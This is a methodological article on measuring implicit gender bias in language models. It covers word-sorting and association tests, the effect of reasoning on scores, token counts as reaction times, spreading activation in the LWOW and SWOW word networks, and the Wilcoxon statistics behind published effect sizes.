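| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 |
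| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

An effect of 0.086 means about seven extra mistakes in 80 trials. As a check, Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the labels marking which trials had switched pairs, and the effect nearly disappeared.

These numbers are far smaller than the scores from the word-sorting test, but they measure something narrower. The rule is easy, and a model that almost never makes mistakes can't show much interference, however strong its associations are. People slow down even when they avoid a mistake, and the human test measures that delay. Cohen and Kincaid therefore treat GPT-5's result as a lack of detectable interference, not as proof that the model is neutral. Each model saw each word only once with each kind of pair, in one wording. Every model also ran at its default settings, which can include reasoning before the answer, so those settings may explain some of the difference between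 models.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026) tested whether this changes scores on the LLM Word Association Test. The researchers used 15 of the original stereotypes and ran the test 50 times per stereotype, model and condition. They switched reasoning on and off in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, with o3, which does. Llama 3.3 70B has no reasoning setting, so they added "let's think step by step" to the prompt.

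Reasoning cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 between the two OpenAI models. Gemini (0.52 and 0.49) and Llama (0.46 in both conditions) showed no significant change. The gender tests followed the same pattern:

| Test | GPT-4.1 → o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.99 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
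| Science | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Power | 0.58 → 0.03 | 0.70 → −0.25 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

The study reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, though a few individual results are larger. Claude's career score fell by 97%, and its power score changed sign, meaning it gave words like *dominant* to women more often than the stereotype would predict.

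Two of the four comparisons are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to step-by-step thinking. The Llama prompt included an instruction to think step by step but kept the instruction not to include any additional text. A model that followed the second instruction could not write out its steps, which would explain why Llama's scores hardly changed. The Claude and Gemini comparisons don't have these problems, but their results disagree.

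To find out whether reasoning weakens associations in general, the researchers ran a version of the test without social groups. Words like *cause* and *restore* are neutral in themselves, but *cause* tends to appear near words for bad things (damage, illness) and *restore* near words for good ones (peace, health). The models had to match each pleasant or unpleasant word with one of two neutral words, one of each type. Without reasoning, they tended to match unpleasant words with words like *cause*. Reasoning did not significantly change the scores in any model, and if anything the average rose slightly.

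So reasoning seems to affect stereotypes in particular. The most likely explanation is that developers train models to avoid stereotypes, and that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply this training before they answer. Developers don't train models to treat a word like *cause* fairly. The researchers didn't analyse what the models wrote while reasoning, so it's unclear whether the models recognised the test, deliberately balanced the lists or did something else. If Claude evens out its answers because the stereotype is obvious in a list of 14 words, it may not do so when the stereotype is harder to spot, as in a long job application.

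Anyone publishing a score should state whether reasoning was on, because on the career test this setting alone changed Claude Opus 4.1's score from nearly the highest possible to nearly zero.

### Reasoning length as a reaction time

Reasoning also provides a possible substitute for the reaction times in the human test, because a tester can count the tokens a model uses on each problem. If a model uses more tokens to sort words when women share a category with careers than when men do, the extra tokens might indicate an association, as extra milliseconds do in a person. This test can detect an association even when every answer is correct, which would solve the problem with GPT-5 above.

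Lee and Lai took this approach in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025). Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, summarises the general finding that reasoning models use more tokens on information that conflicts with an association than on information that fits it.

This is comparable to a reaction time only if token counts rise and fall with human response times. De Varda and colleagues found in 2025 that they do on seven kinds of reasoning problem, including arithmetic and logic, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.89. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested a task whose difficulty is harder to see from the form of the problem. In an online experiment, 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what happened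 in between. Seven reasoning models did the same 160 items. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur adjusted for length. The correlations between token counts and response times then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

Token counts vary from run to run, and averaging helps. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging 25 runs with some randomness in the output raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, and the figure settled after 19 runs. DeepSeek V3, which isn't a reasoning model and was only told to think step by step, reached a correlation of 0.20, not significantly lower than the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1.

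Davidson studied judgments with no correct answer, which are closer to stereotypes. 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. The choice is harder when both posts contain the same slur, because the slur can't distinguish them. People took 31% longer on those pairs, and six reasoning models used between 51% and 306% more tokens. The correlation between tokens and response times was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson grouped the pairs by type of offensive language and averaged within groups.

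A token count from a single answer is therefore very weak evidence, so a tester needs averages over many words and runs. Even then, similar averages don't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way. Davidson notes that models may have learned in training to write more about problems that look hard, and that some of the text may have little to do with the computation behind the answer.

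In a stereotype test, a model may produce more text for a switched pairing because it discusses whether to mention the stereotype, rather than because the pairing is harder to process. A raw token count doesn't distinguish between these causes. Where a developer releases the full reasoning text, a tester can read a sample and separately count the answers that discuss gender bias. None of these response-time studies both timed people on an association test and counted a model's tokens on the same words, which would be the most direct check of the comparison.

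## Simulating priming in a network of word associations

The remaining substitute for reaction time is simulated activation that spreads through a network of the model's own word associations. Abramski and colleagues developed this test in 2024 and 2025. Its main advantage is that people can supply associations too, so the same calculation gives a human score.

### Collecting the associations

The largest English collection of free associations is the Small World of Words (SWOW), with responses from thousands of people to about 12,000 cue words. Each cue has 100 sets of three responses.

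Abramski and colleagues gave the same cues to Mistral 7B (Mistral), Llama 3.1 8B (Llama3) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (Haiku), and called the resulting dataset the LLM World of Words (LWOW). The prompt asked for the first three words the model associates with the cue and no other text. It included one example, the cue *sea* with the responses *water*, *beach* and *sun*. The team repeated the prompt 100 times for every cue.

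The team cleaned the responses by correcting spelling, turning plural nouns into singulars (*men* became *man*) and deleting duplicates within each set of three. This merged some cues, leaving 11,545. Some nonsense remained, including in the human data, where one response was "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations". Mistral often gave *input*, *output* and *association*, which fit few of the cues and probably came from the wording of the prompt.

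The human and Haiku datasets have the same format, but the human responses to a cue come from many people and describe a population rather than any one person, while Haiku's all come from one model and differ only because the software picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. In total, people gave 116,640 different responses, Llama3 gave 105,367, Mistral gave 41,369 and Haiku gave 15,275.

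### Building the network

Every word becomes a node, and a link joins each cue to each of its responses. The link's weight is the number of times the cue produced that response. If *dog* produced *cat* 20 times, the link from *dog* to *cat* has a weight of 20. The team then dropped the direction of the links, keeping the larger weight when two words were linked both ways. If *cat* also produced *dog* 25 times, the single link between them has a weight of 25.

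Dropping the direction simplifies the calculation but loses information. *Nurturing* may make people think of *mother* much more often than the reverse. The network can't show this difference, although a priming test is supposed to measure the effect of one word on another.

The team filtered each network in three steps. They kept only words that appear in WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, then removed every link with a weight of 1, and finally kept only the largest connected part. These are the results:

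| Network | Words | Links | Average links per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26 |
| Mistral | 20,339 | 199,103 | 20 |
| Llama3 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28 |
| Haiku | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8 |

Filtering removed 73% of the links in the human network but only 17% of those in Haiku's, largely because people give many responses that nobody else gives. Even among the words that a model's network shares with the human one, 69% of the human links are missing from Mistral's network, 70% from Llama3's and 84% from Haiku's.

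### Spreading the activation

The tester puts some activation on one gender word, the prime, and lets it spread. At each step, every active word keeps a fixed share of its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. In symbols, the new activation of word *j* is

new a(j) = r × a(j) + (1 − r) × [sum over neighbours i of a(i) × w(i, j) / W(i)]

where r is the share that a word keeps, w(i, j) is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, and W(i) is the total weight of all the links of *i*. Siew (2019), in *spreadr*, introduced a free package for the statistics language R that does this calculation. Citraro, Haim and colleagues (2026), in *SpreadPy*, provide an alternative in Python.

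Here is a toy network of four words with invented weights: *woman*–*man* 12, *woman*–*gentle* 6, *woman*–*strong* 2, *man*–*strong* 6 and *man*–*gentle* 2. Each word keeps half its activation at each step, and *woman* starts with 100.

| Step | woman | man | gentle | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 40.25 | 33.75 | 16.5 | 9.5 |

In the first step, *woman* keeps 50 and passes on the other 50. Its links have a total weight of 20, so *man* gets 12/20 of the 50, *gentle* gets 6/20 and *strong* gets 2/20. In the second step, *gentle* keeps 7.5 of its 15 and gets 7.5 directly from *woman* and 1.5 through *man*, for a total of 16.5. *Strong* keeps 2.5 and gets 2.5 directly from *woman* and 4.5 through *man*, for a total of 9.5, so almost half of its activation has come through *man*.

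The weights are symmetrical, so starting at *man* reverses the pattern, giving 16.5 at *strong* and 9.5 at *gentle*. If we treat these activation levels as association strengths, the shared subtraction from the first section gives a score of 16.5 − 9.5 = 7.

The activation levels can also be read as probabilities. A random walker starts at *woman* and, at each step, either stays put (half the time) or follows a link chosen at random according to its weight. After two steps, the walker has a 16.5% chance of being at *gentle*. Siew points out that spreading activation and random walks give similar results, and that calculating the spread directly is much faster than simulating hundreds of thousands of walks.

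### The settings

Abramski and colleagues give the prime as many units of activation as there are words in the network. Each word keeps half of its activation at each step, which is the default in *spreadr*. The simulation runs for twice as many steps as the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two words that are farthest apart.

The starting amount doesn't affect the comparison, because doubling it doubles every activation level. The other two settings do affect it. The toy network has a diameter of 2, because *gentle* and *strong* are two links apart, so under the team's rule the simulation would run for four steps instead of two. After four steps, *gentle* has 15.4 and *strong* has 13.0, so the gap has shrunk from 7 to 2.4. After ten steps, the gap has almost disappeared, with both words at about 14.3.

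In any connected network where words keep part of their activation and none is lost, the activation eventually settles into a pattern that depends only on the total weight of each word's links, not on where it started. A score from this test therefore measures what is left of the prime's influence when the simulation stops. Larger networks may take longer to settle, but the rule bases the number of steps on the network's diameter, which a single remote word can increase by 1, adding two steps for every word in the network. Two networks can also run for different numbers of steps, which makes their scores harder to compare.

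Siew describes the choice of values as "somewhat arbitrary" and recommends checking that the results hold across a range of them. Keeping half the activation and losing none is a common choice in work with the package, including *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia*, but it isn't necessarily right for a gender test. Abramski and colleagues published gender results for only one combination of settings, so anyone repeating the work should try several.

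Citraro and colleagues instead record the highest activation a word reaches and the step at which this occurs. In the toy network, the activation of *gentle* peaks at 16.5 after two steps when the prime is *woman*, but climbs slowly towards 14.3 when the prime is *man*. Peak activation still reflects some of the difference between the primes however long the simulation runs, so it would be a useful second measure.

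### Normalising and subtracting

Well-connected words receive activation from almost any prime. To compensate, Abramski and colleagues put the activation levels in a table with one column for each gender word and one row for each word in the network. They rescale the columns first, then the rows.

The gender test rescales values with the L2 norm, dividing each number in a column or row by the square root of the sum of the squares in that column or row. In the toy network, the row for *gentle* contains 16.5 (from *woman*) and 9.5 (from *man*). The square root of 16.5² + 9.5² is 19.04, so the rescaled values are 0.87 and 0.50. The column step makes no difference here because the two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order. A word with ten times as much activation from both primes would get the same two values.

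The last step compares the two members of each gender pair. For a word in the female set, the difference is the level after the female prime minus the level after the male prime. For a word in the male set, the subtraction is reversed. A positive difference therefore always means a stereotype-consistent association. The difference for *gentle* is 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37. The team summarises the 125 differences for each set with an effect size from the Wilcoxon test, which depends on their signs and ranking.

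### The check against human priming

The simulation is only useful if activation levels correspond to real priming. To check this, Abramski and colleagues took 50 target words from a large lexical decision experiment in which people saw each target after a related prime and after an unrelated one. For example, *Britain* followed either *England* or *like*, and *dill* followed either *pickle* or *cane*. The team activated all the primes in each of the four networks and recorded the targets' activation levels.

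| Network | Effect of related compared with unrelated primes | Correlation of activation with human reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.870 | −0.626 |
| Mistral | 0.859 | −0.615 |
| Llama3 | 0.869 | −0.614 |
| Haiku | 0.866 | −0.662 |

The correlations are negative because more activation should go with faster responses. The effect sizes are about as large as the one for human reaction times (0.87) and about the maximum this measure can reach with 50 targets, as the next section explains. Related primes therefore send more activation than unrelated primes to almost every target.

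The networks meet this basic requirement, but the check was easy. The preprint of the dataset paper shows that people had substantial priming for all 50 targets, with speedups of 0.68 to 1.46 standard deviations from the related prime. Many of the related primes and their targets are near-synonyms, such as *coward* and *wimp*, or halves of a fixed expression, such as *hula* and *hoop*. The team does not explain how it chose the 50 targets.

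The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Half of the 100 pairs are related and half are unrelated, so any measure that separates the two halves will correlate with reaction time. A label that only marks each pair as related or unrelated correlates with the listed reaction times at about −0.75, more strongly than any of the networks. The networks' correlations therefore don't show that activation can rank pairs within the related half. A gender test needs that ranking, because *woman* and *man* are both loosely related to *gentle*.

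The check also does not separate good networks from poor ones. Haiku's network lacks 84% of the human links between shared words but has the strongest correlation. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), however, suggests that models' associations fit human response times less well than people's do. The frequency of an association correlated more weakly with those times in norms from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B than in the human norms.

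A better check would measure the correlation within the related pairs alone, or use pairs that people find only moderately related. A third option, suggested by the experiment of Lemm and colleagues, is to simulate gender priming for words with known human reaction times, such as *nurse* and *engineer*.

### The gender results

For the gender test, the team used the five gender pairs and 50 traits described in the section on choosing words. Abramski and colleagues gave the numbers in a preprint of December 2024. The published version of the paper omits them, and the 2025 methods paper shows the results as a chart. The preprint subtracts male primes from female ones throughout, so it prints the effects for the male set as negative. In this table, positive always means stereotyped:

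| Network | Female set | Male set |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Mistral | 0.323 | 0.200 |
| Llama3 | 0.153 | 0.722 |
| Haiku | 0.669 | 0.412 |

All eight effects are in the stereotyped direction. The human network has the strongest stereotypes overall, and its two effects are nearly equal. Mistral has the weakest overall. Llama3 has the largest effect in the table for male traits and the smallest for female traits, which is discussed in the section on scoring female and male stereotypes separately. The effects for male traits in Mistral and female traits in Llama3 are significant at p < 0.05, and the other six are significant at p < 0.001.

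The team also compared the activation levels of individual pairs with those in the human network. The correlations were between 0.63 and 0.67, except for Llama3's female set, where the correlation was 0.33. Mistral had the highest correlations for both sets but the weakest stereotypes overall. Evidently, activation levels in two networks can correlate for reasons that have little to do with the gap between female and male primes.

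The table supports the claim that female and male primes differ more consistently in the pooled associations of many English speakers than in those of three small models. It does not establish that people are more biased than the models, because the networks also differ in size and density, and possibly in the number of steps. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared the structure of association networks from the same three models with human ones and found consistent differences, which were largest for Haiku. The scores may partly reflect those differences.

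### Which words produce the scores

The activation levels of single pairs are often more informative than the effect sizes. *Mother* is strongly associated with *nurturing* in all four networks. In the human network, *forceful* receives far more activation from *masculine* than from *feminine*. Haiku's network departs from the general pattern by associating *courageous* much more with *female* than with *male*.

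The strong links between *masculine* and male traits in general, noted in the section on choosing words, may be partly grammatical. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) found that models giving associations in Slovene tend to give near-synonyms and seldom change the part of speech. If they do the same in English, they will often respond to an adjective such as *masculine* with other adjectives, including some on the trait list, and to a noun such as *father* mostly with nouns. The adjective pair would then contribute more to the score for reasons unrelated to the strength of the stereotype.

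The preprint notes that *mother* and *masculine* give higher activation to the traits "across the board" and suggests that these two words may carry more bias. But higher activation across the board doesn't imply more bias. If *mother* sends more activation than *father* to both *gentle* and *forceful*, the pair raises the score for the female set and lowers the score for the male set. This skew cancels when the tester averages the two sets.

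### The paths between words

With an association network, the tester can also see which words lie between a prime and a target. Abramski and colleagues mapped these paths, which they call "mindset streams", from *feminine* and *masculine* to *compassionate* and *forceful* in both the human network and Haiku's.

The stereotype-consistent paths were generally shorter. In Haiku's network, *feminine* leads to *compassionate* through *gentle*. The paths from *masculine* to *compassionate* are longer and run through words such as *gender*, *woman* and *gentle*. In the human network, many words on the inconsistent paths relate to sex, but none on the consistent paths do.

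The team also coloured each word by how pleasant people rate it. In the human network, unpleasant words outnumber pleasant ones between *feminine* and *forceful*, and the reverse is true between *masculine* and *compassionate*. The team suggests that people may view a woman who defies the female stereotype more negatively than a man who defies the male one.

A simpler explanation is that *forceful* is a less pleasant word than *compassionate*, so the words near it are probably less pleasant too. Testing the team's idea would require comparing the paths from *feminine* and from *masculine* to the same target, ideally for many targets. The article is also inconsistent about Haiku. Its results section reports the same pattern of unpleasant words for Haiku as for the human network, but its discussion treats the pattern as present in people and absent in Haiku.

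Path lengths are not comparable between the two networks either. The inconsistent paths are longer in Haiku's network than in the human one, but Haiku's words have only 8 links on average, compared with 26 in the human network, so most paths through Haiku's network are likely to be longer. The paths are most useful for finding out why a particular pair has an unexpected score.

### How normalisation affects the result

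The team could have used the L1 norm, which divides each number by the sum of the numbers, instead of the L2 norm. Both gave the same general pattern on the gender test. But the choice changed the results when Abramski and colleagues measured which emotions each network associates with *Democrat* and *Republican*. With the L2 norm, each network associated all eight emotions more with one party. The human network, for example, associated both joy and sadness more with Republicans. With the L1 norm, the human network associated negative emotions more with Republicans and positive ones more with Democrats.

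A likely reason is that the L2 norm divides a prime's column by a larger number when the activation is concentrated on a few words. If no activation is lost, every prime's column has the same sum, so dividing by the sum leaves the comparison between primes unchanged.

Suppose that *Democrat* and *Republican* each start with 100 units and each send 20 to *joy*. *Democrat* sends its other 80 units to three other words in amounts of 60, 10 and 10, while *Republican* sends 30, 25 and 25. L2 normalization then divides the *Democrat* column by 64.8 and the *Republican* column by 50.5. *Joy* ends up with 0.31 for *Democrat* and 0.40 for *Republican*, although both sent it the same amount. Normalization shifts every other word towards *Republican* by the same factor, which would explain why emotions as different as joy and sadness leaned the same way.

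The team chose the L1 norm for the emotions because its results fit a psychological theory in which opposite emotions should be associated with opposite parties. This is risky because a method tuned to give the expected answer can't provide independent evidence for that answer. It's safer to report results for both norms.

Rescaling the rows also causes a problem, because the result for *woman* and *man* then depends on which other primes are in the table. Suppose the tester adds *lamb* to the toy network's table as a third prime, and it sends 30 units to *gentle* and 2 to *strong*. If all the columns have the same L2 length, only the row step matters. The difference between *woman* and *man* for *gentle* then falls from 0.37 to 0.20, even though the links between the four original words haven't changed. The difference for *strong* stays at 0.37.

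In the gender test, *masculine* has the same role as *lamb*. It sends so much activation to many male traits that it shrinks the differences between *father* and *mother* and between *man* and *woman* for those traits. The row step can change which differences are largest, though not their direction, and the effect size depends on how the differences rank. Abramski and colleagues did not test how much this matters. One way to test it would be to make a separate table for each gender pair, so that each prime shares a table only with the prime it is compared with.

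### Ambiguous words and the wording of the prompt

The network has one node per spelling, so it combines different meanings of several of the 50 traits. *Kind* can mean a type, *tender* can describe meat, and *warm* usually refers to temperature. *Superior* is in the male set, but a mother superior is the head of a convent, so a link between *mother* and *superior* may come from that title rather than the trait.

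Compound words cause a similar problem. A person who answers *man* to the cue *gentle* may be thinking of *gentleman*, but the test would count the answer as an association between men and gentleness, which would lower the score for the female set. A tester can check for this by looking up the responses to *gentle* in the published data and rerunning the test without the suspicious links.

All the LWOW responses come from a single prompt, and the team acknowledges that models can be very sensitive to wording. The example in the prompt, *sea* with *water*, *beach* and *sun*, may lead a model to name things that occur together in a scene and give fewer opposites or descriptions. Repeating the same prompt a hundred times can't show whether it does. A tester could run a few hundred cues, including all the gender and stereotype words, with two or three other wordings and different examples. If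 the responses changed a lot, the scores would probably change too.

### The human baseline

Most of the people whose responses make up the human network are native English speakers, largely from the United States and Britain. Their associations are a reasonable comparison for a model that answers in English, but they don't represent people in general. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) could provide a baseline for German. A tester would also need German responses from the models and a way to handle the feminine and masculine forms of many German nouns.

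People and models may also differ in how they do the task, apart from any stereotype. *The truth is no diaper* found that models almost never gave the opposite of the cue word, while people often do. *Woman* and *man* are the most obvious opposites in a gender test. With the link between them removed from the toy network and the links to the traits unchanged, *gentle* has an activation of 37.5 and *strong* has 12.5 after two steps from *woman*. The gap grows from 7 to 25 because activation no longer spreads from one gender word to the other.

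So a model that rarely answers *man* to *woman* could look more stereotyped than people even if it associated both words with the traits in the same way. This can't explain why the human network scored highest overall, since it would push the results in the opposite direction. The Slovene finding also rests on only 40 cues. But comparisons of models with people should report the weights of the links between the paired gender words, because these weights directly affect the score.

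### Newer models

Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku were current in 2024 and are far behind today's leading models. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the gender results on newer models. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* reused the human, Mistral and Llama3 associations with the 172-word list and added networks built from definitions and categories, but no new models.

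Guilbeault and Desikan come closest to an independent check of the data. They reanalysed the human and model associations and found that people and all three models gave more male-associated responses to abstract cues than to concrete ones, although the task never mentioned gender. This confirms that the datasets contain gender associations, but it doesn't test the simulation, because the analysis used the responses directly.

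Associations from some later or larger models already exist. In the Slovene study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses overlapped more with the human norms than those of any other model tested. The norms from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B use the same English cues as SWOW, so a tester could build networks from them and run the gender test without collecting new data. Llama 3.1 70B would be particularly useful because it belongs to the same family as the Llama 3.1 8B model in the original study, and comparing the two could show whether the lopsided result for Llama3 also appears in a larger model.

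For a current model, the tester also has to decide whether to allow reasoning. The task asks for the first words that come to mind, and a model that reasons before answering is doing a different task. Reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Opus 4.1's score on the career test in the previous section, so it could change free associations too. The tester could check this by running a sample of cues with reasoning on and off before paying for more than a million prompts.

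## Computing effect sizes and significance

Association and priming tests both produce a list of differences between stereotype-consistent and stereotype-inconsistent pairs. Researchers usually summarise these differences with a p-value and an effect size. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had no stereotype and only chance produced the differences. The effect size is a standardised measure of how large or how consistent the differences are.

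A p-value depends heavily on the number of words in the list. A weak effect that is far from significant with 25 words can be highly significant with 1,000, even though the model's associations are no stronger. A very small p-value therefore doesn't show that a model is very stereotyped. But a large effect from a handful of words may be due to chance, so readers need both the effect size and the p-value.

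### Four scales that look alike

Each route to a score has its own effect size, and the same number means something different on each:

| Measure | Range | What 0.7 means |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size (d) | −2 to 2 | The averages of the two word sets lie 0.7 standard deviations apart |
| Log-odds shift | No limit | The priming sentence doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender |
| Choice score from word sorting | −1 to 1 | The model sorts, for example, 85% of each set by stereotype |
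| Wilcoxon effect size (r) | About −0.87 to 0.87 | About 90% of the total of the ranks (explained below) falls on the stereotyped side |

No formula converts one of these effect sizes into another without the original data. Even two measures calculated from the same answers can give different results. Suppose one model's accuracy on a sorting rule falls from 99% to 97% when the categories are switched, and another's falls from 60% to 58%. Both drops are two percentage points, but in log odds the first is 1.12 and the second is 0.08. Cohen and Kincaid calculated both measures for their sorting test, which is sensible when models make very few mistakes.

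The labels "small", "medium" and "large" don't transfer between d and r either. A d of 0.5 is medium by convention, but rstatix's *Wilcoxon Effect Size*, the manual page for a function in the statistics language R, calls an r of 0.5 large. It attributes its cut-offs to common use in publications "and on the internet", which is a weak justification.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test suits paired differences, such as the activation of *gentle* after *woman* minus its activation after *man*. It uses the sign and the rank of each difference but not its exact size. Here are five invented differences for words in the female set:

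| Word | Difference | Rank by size, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|
| gentle | +0.37 | 5 |
| warm | +0.21 | 4 |
| tender | +0.12 | 3 |
| kind | −0.05 | 2 |
| quiet | +0.02 | 1 |

The positive differences have ranks that add up to 13, and the one negative difference has rank 2. If the model had no stereotype, each rank would be equally likely to fall on either side, so the positive ranks would average half the total of 15, or 7.5. With n pairs, their standard deviation would be

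√[n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 24]

which is 3.71 for five pairs. The z-score measures how far the result lies from the average in standard deviations, so z = (13 − 7.5) / 3.71 = 1.48. The effect size is

r = z / √n

which gives 1.48 / √5 = 0.66.

With so few pairs, the tester can work out the p-value by counting. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and in three of them the negative ranks add up to 2 or less. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the predicted direction, is therefore 3/32, or 0.09. The two-sided p-value, which counts equally extreme results in both directions, is 0.19. The effect is "large" by the usual cut-offs but not statistically significant.

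Ranks protect the result from a single extreme word. If the difference for *gentle* were ten times as large, r would still be 0.66. But r would also stay at 0.66 if all five differences were a hundredth of their size. A high r shows only that the differences are mostly in the same direction, so the tester has to report the differences themselves to show whether they are large enough to matter.

Software can also hide the direction of an effect. The rstatix function returns a value between 0 and almost 1, so a model that consistently reverses the stereotype gets the same r as one that consistently follows it. Mangiafico's *wilcoxonPairedR* keeps the sign, but its documentation warns that R may put the groups in alphabetical order. *Female* then comes before *male*, so a positive r means stronger activation after the female primes, which is stereotypical for *gentle* but counter-stereotypical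 for *forceful*.

### Why r stops at about 0.87

An r of 1 looks as if it should be the maximum, but it is out of reach in practice. The largest possible z occurs when every difference has the expected sign. The positive ranks then add up to the full total, n(n + 1)/2, which is n(n + 1)/4 above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation and by √n gives

maximum r = √[3(n + 1) / (2(2n + 1))]

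The largest possible r without ties is 0.905 for five pairs, 0.870 for 50 and 0.868 for 125. It approaches √0.75, or 0.866, as the number of pairs grows. An entry on RDocumentation, a site that hosts R manuals, confirms that r can't reach 1 or −1 unless some of the differences are tied.

A related measure, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, is easier to interpret than r because its maximum is 1. It is the sum of the positive ranks minus the sum of the negative ranks, divided by the sum of all the ranks. In the example it is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Without ties, r equals the rank-biserial correlation multiplied by the maximum r for that n, here 0.73 × 0.905 = 0.66. In a medical example with ten pairs, *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives an r of 0.209 and a rank-biserial correlation of 0.236, ignoring the sign.

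### Rereading the network scores

This ceiling affects how to interpret the spreading-activation results. Abramski and colleagues do not print their effect size formula, so the calculations below assume z/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The published numbers fit this formula, and the human network's score of 0.870 in the check against human priming is exactly the maximum it allows for 50 pairs. Mangiafico notes that some sources use the total number of observations instead, but that would cap the score at 0.62 here. The team's code, on GitHub and Zenodo, is worth checking to confirm the formula before reusing the scores.

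On this assumption, the ranks with the wrong sign add up to 0 in the human network, 1 in Llama3's, 3 in Haiku's and 8 in Mistral's, out of a total of 1,275 for 50 differences. In Llama3's network, for example, a single target had slightly more activation after the unrelated prime. All four networks are at or just below the maximum, so this check cannot be used to rank them.

The gender effects are further from the ceiling and more informative:

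| Network and word set | r | Share of maximum | z if n = 125 | z if n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, female | 0.686 | 79% | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Humans, male | 0.695 | 80% | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Mistral, female | 0.323 | 37% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistral, male | 0.200 | 23% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama3, female | 0.153 | 18% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama3, male | 0.722 | 83% | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Haiku, female | 0.669 | 77% | 7.5 | 3.3 |
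| Haiku, male | 0.412 | 47% | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The maximum effect is below 1, and 0.69 is about four fifths of it, so the human stereotypes are more consistent than 0.69 would suggest on a scale that ended at 1.

An effect is significant at the 0.05 level if z exceeds 1.96 in a two-sided test or 1.64 in a one-sided test. The preprint marks Llama3's female effect as significant, but its z of 1.7 is significant only in a one-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers predicted the direction in advance, as they presumably did here, but a paper should state which test it used.

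### 125 differences from 25 words

The last column of the table matters more than the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests. Each effect comes from 125 differences, which the team obtained by crossing 25 stereotype words with five gender pairs. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are independent, and these are not. If *nurturing* has unusually strong links to words about women, it will probably produce a large difference for *mother* and *father*, another for *woman* and *man*, and so on, so the test counts the same fact about *nurturing* up to five times.

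In the extreme case, where the five differences for each word are exact copies, the effect size would hardly change, but z would be √5, or about 2.2, times too large. The last column shows z with each r unchanged but only the 25 words counted as evidence. Llama3's female effect and both of Mistral's effects are then no longer significant. The other five still are, though Haiku's male effect is only just significant.

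This correction is rough because the five differences for each word are not identical. Averaging them removes some noise, which could raise or lower r, and running the test on the 25 averages would show which. Even 25 may overstate the number of independent observations, since *gentle* and *tender* are near-synonyms, and activation that reaches one is likely to reach the other.

The gender pairs are a sample too. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about gender words in general, and not just these five pairs, has to allow for *mother* and *father* behaving differently from *girl* and *boy*. A simple model of the data is

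difference = overall effect + word effect + pair effect + remainder

The word effect is what is peculiar to a stereotype word, and the pair effect is what is peculiar to a gender pair. If these parts vary independently, the variance of the average over all 125 differences is

(variance of word effects)/25 + (variance of pair effects)/5 + (variance of remainder)/125

Suppose each part has a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average, the square root of this variance, is then 0.050. A tester who treated the 125 differences as independent would get 0.015, and an average difference of 0.04 would look significant, with a z of 2.6 instead of the correct 0.8.

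Adding stereotype words hardly reduces the standard error in this example. Increasing their number from 25 to 86 lowers it only to 0.046, because most of the uncertainty comes from having five gender pairs. Using 20 gender pairs with the original 25 words would lower it to 0.030. In a real test, how much each change helps depends on how much the pairs differ, which a tester can estimate from the data.

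Five pairs are also too few for a separate Wilcoxon test to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Even if the average difference had the expected sign for all five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06.

### Repeated runs are not a sample of models

Chat models answer differently from run to run, so researchers repeat their prompts. Repetition makes the score for one model on one prompt more precise, and with enough runs even a trivial bias becomes statistically significant. But more runs add no evidence about other words, prompts or models. Bai and colleagues' 50 runs of the career test, for example, all use the same few career and family words.

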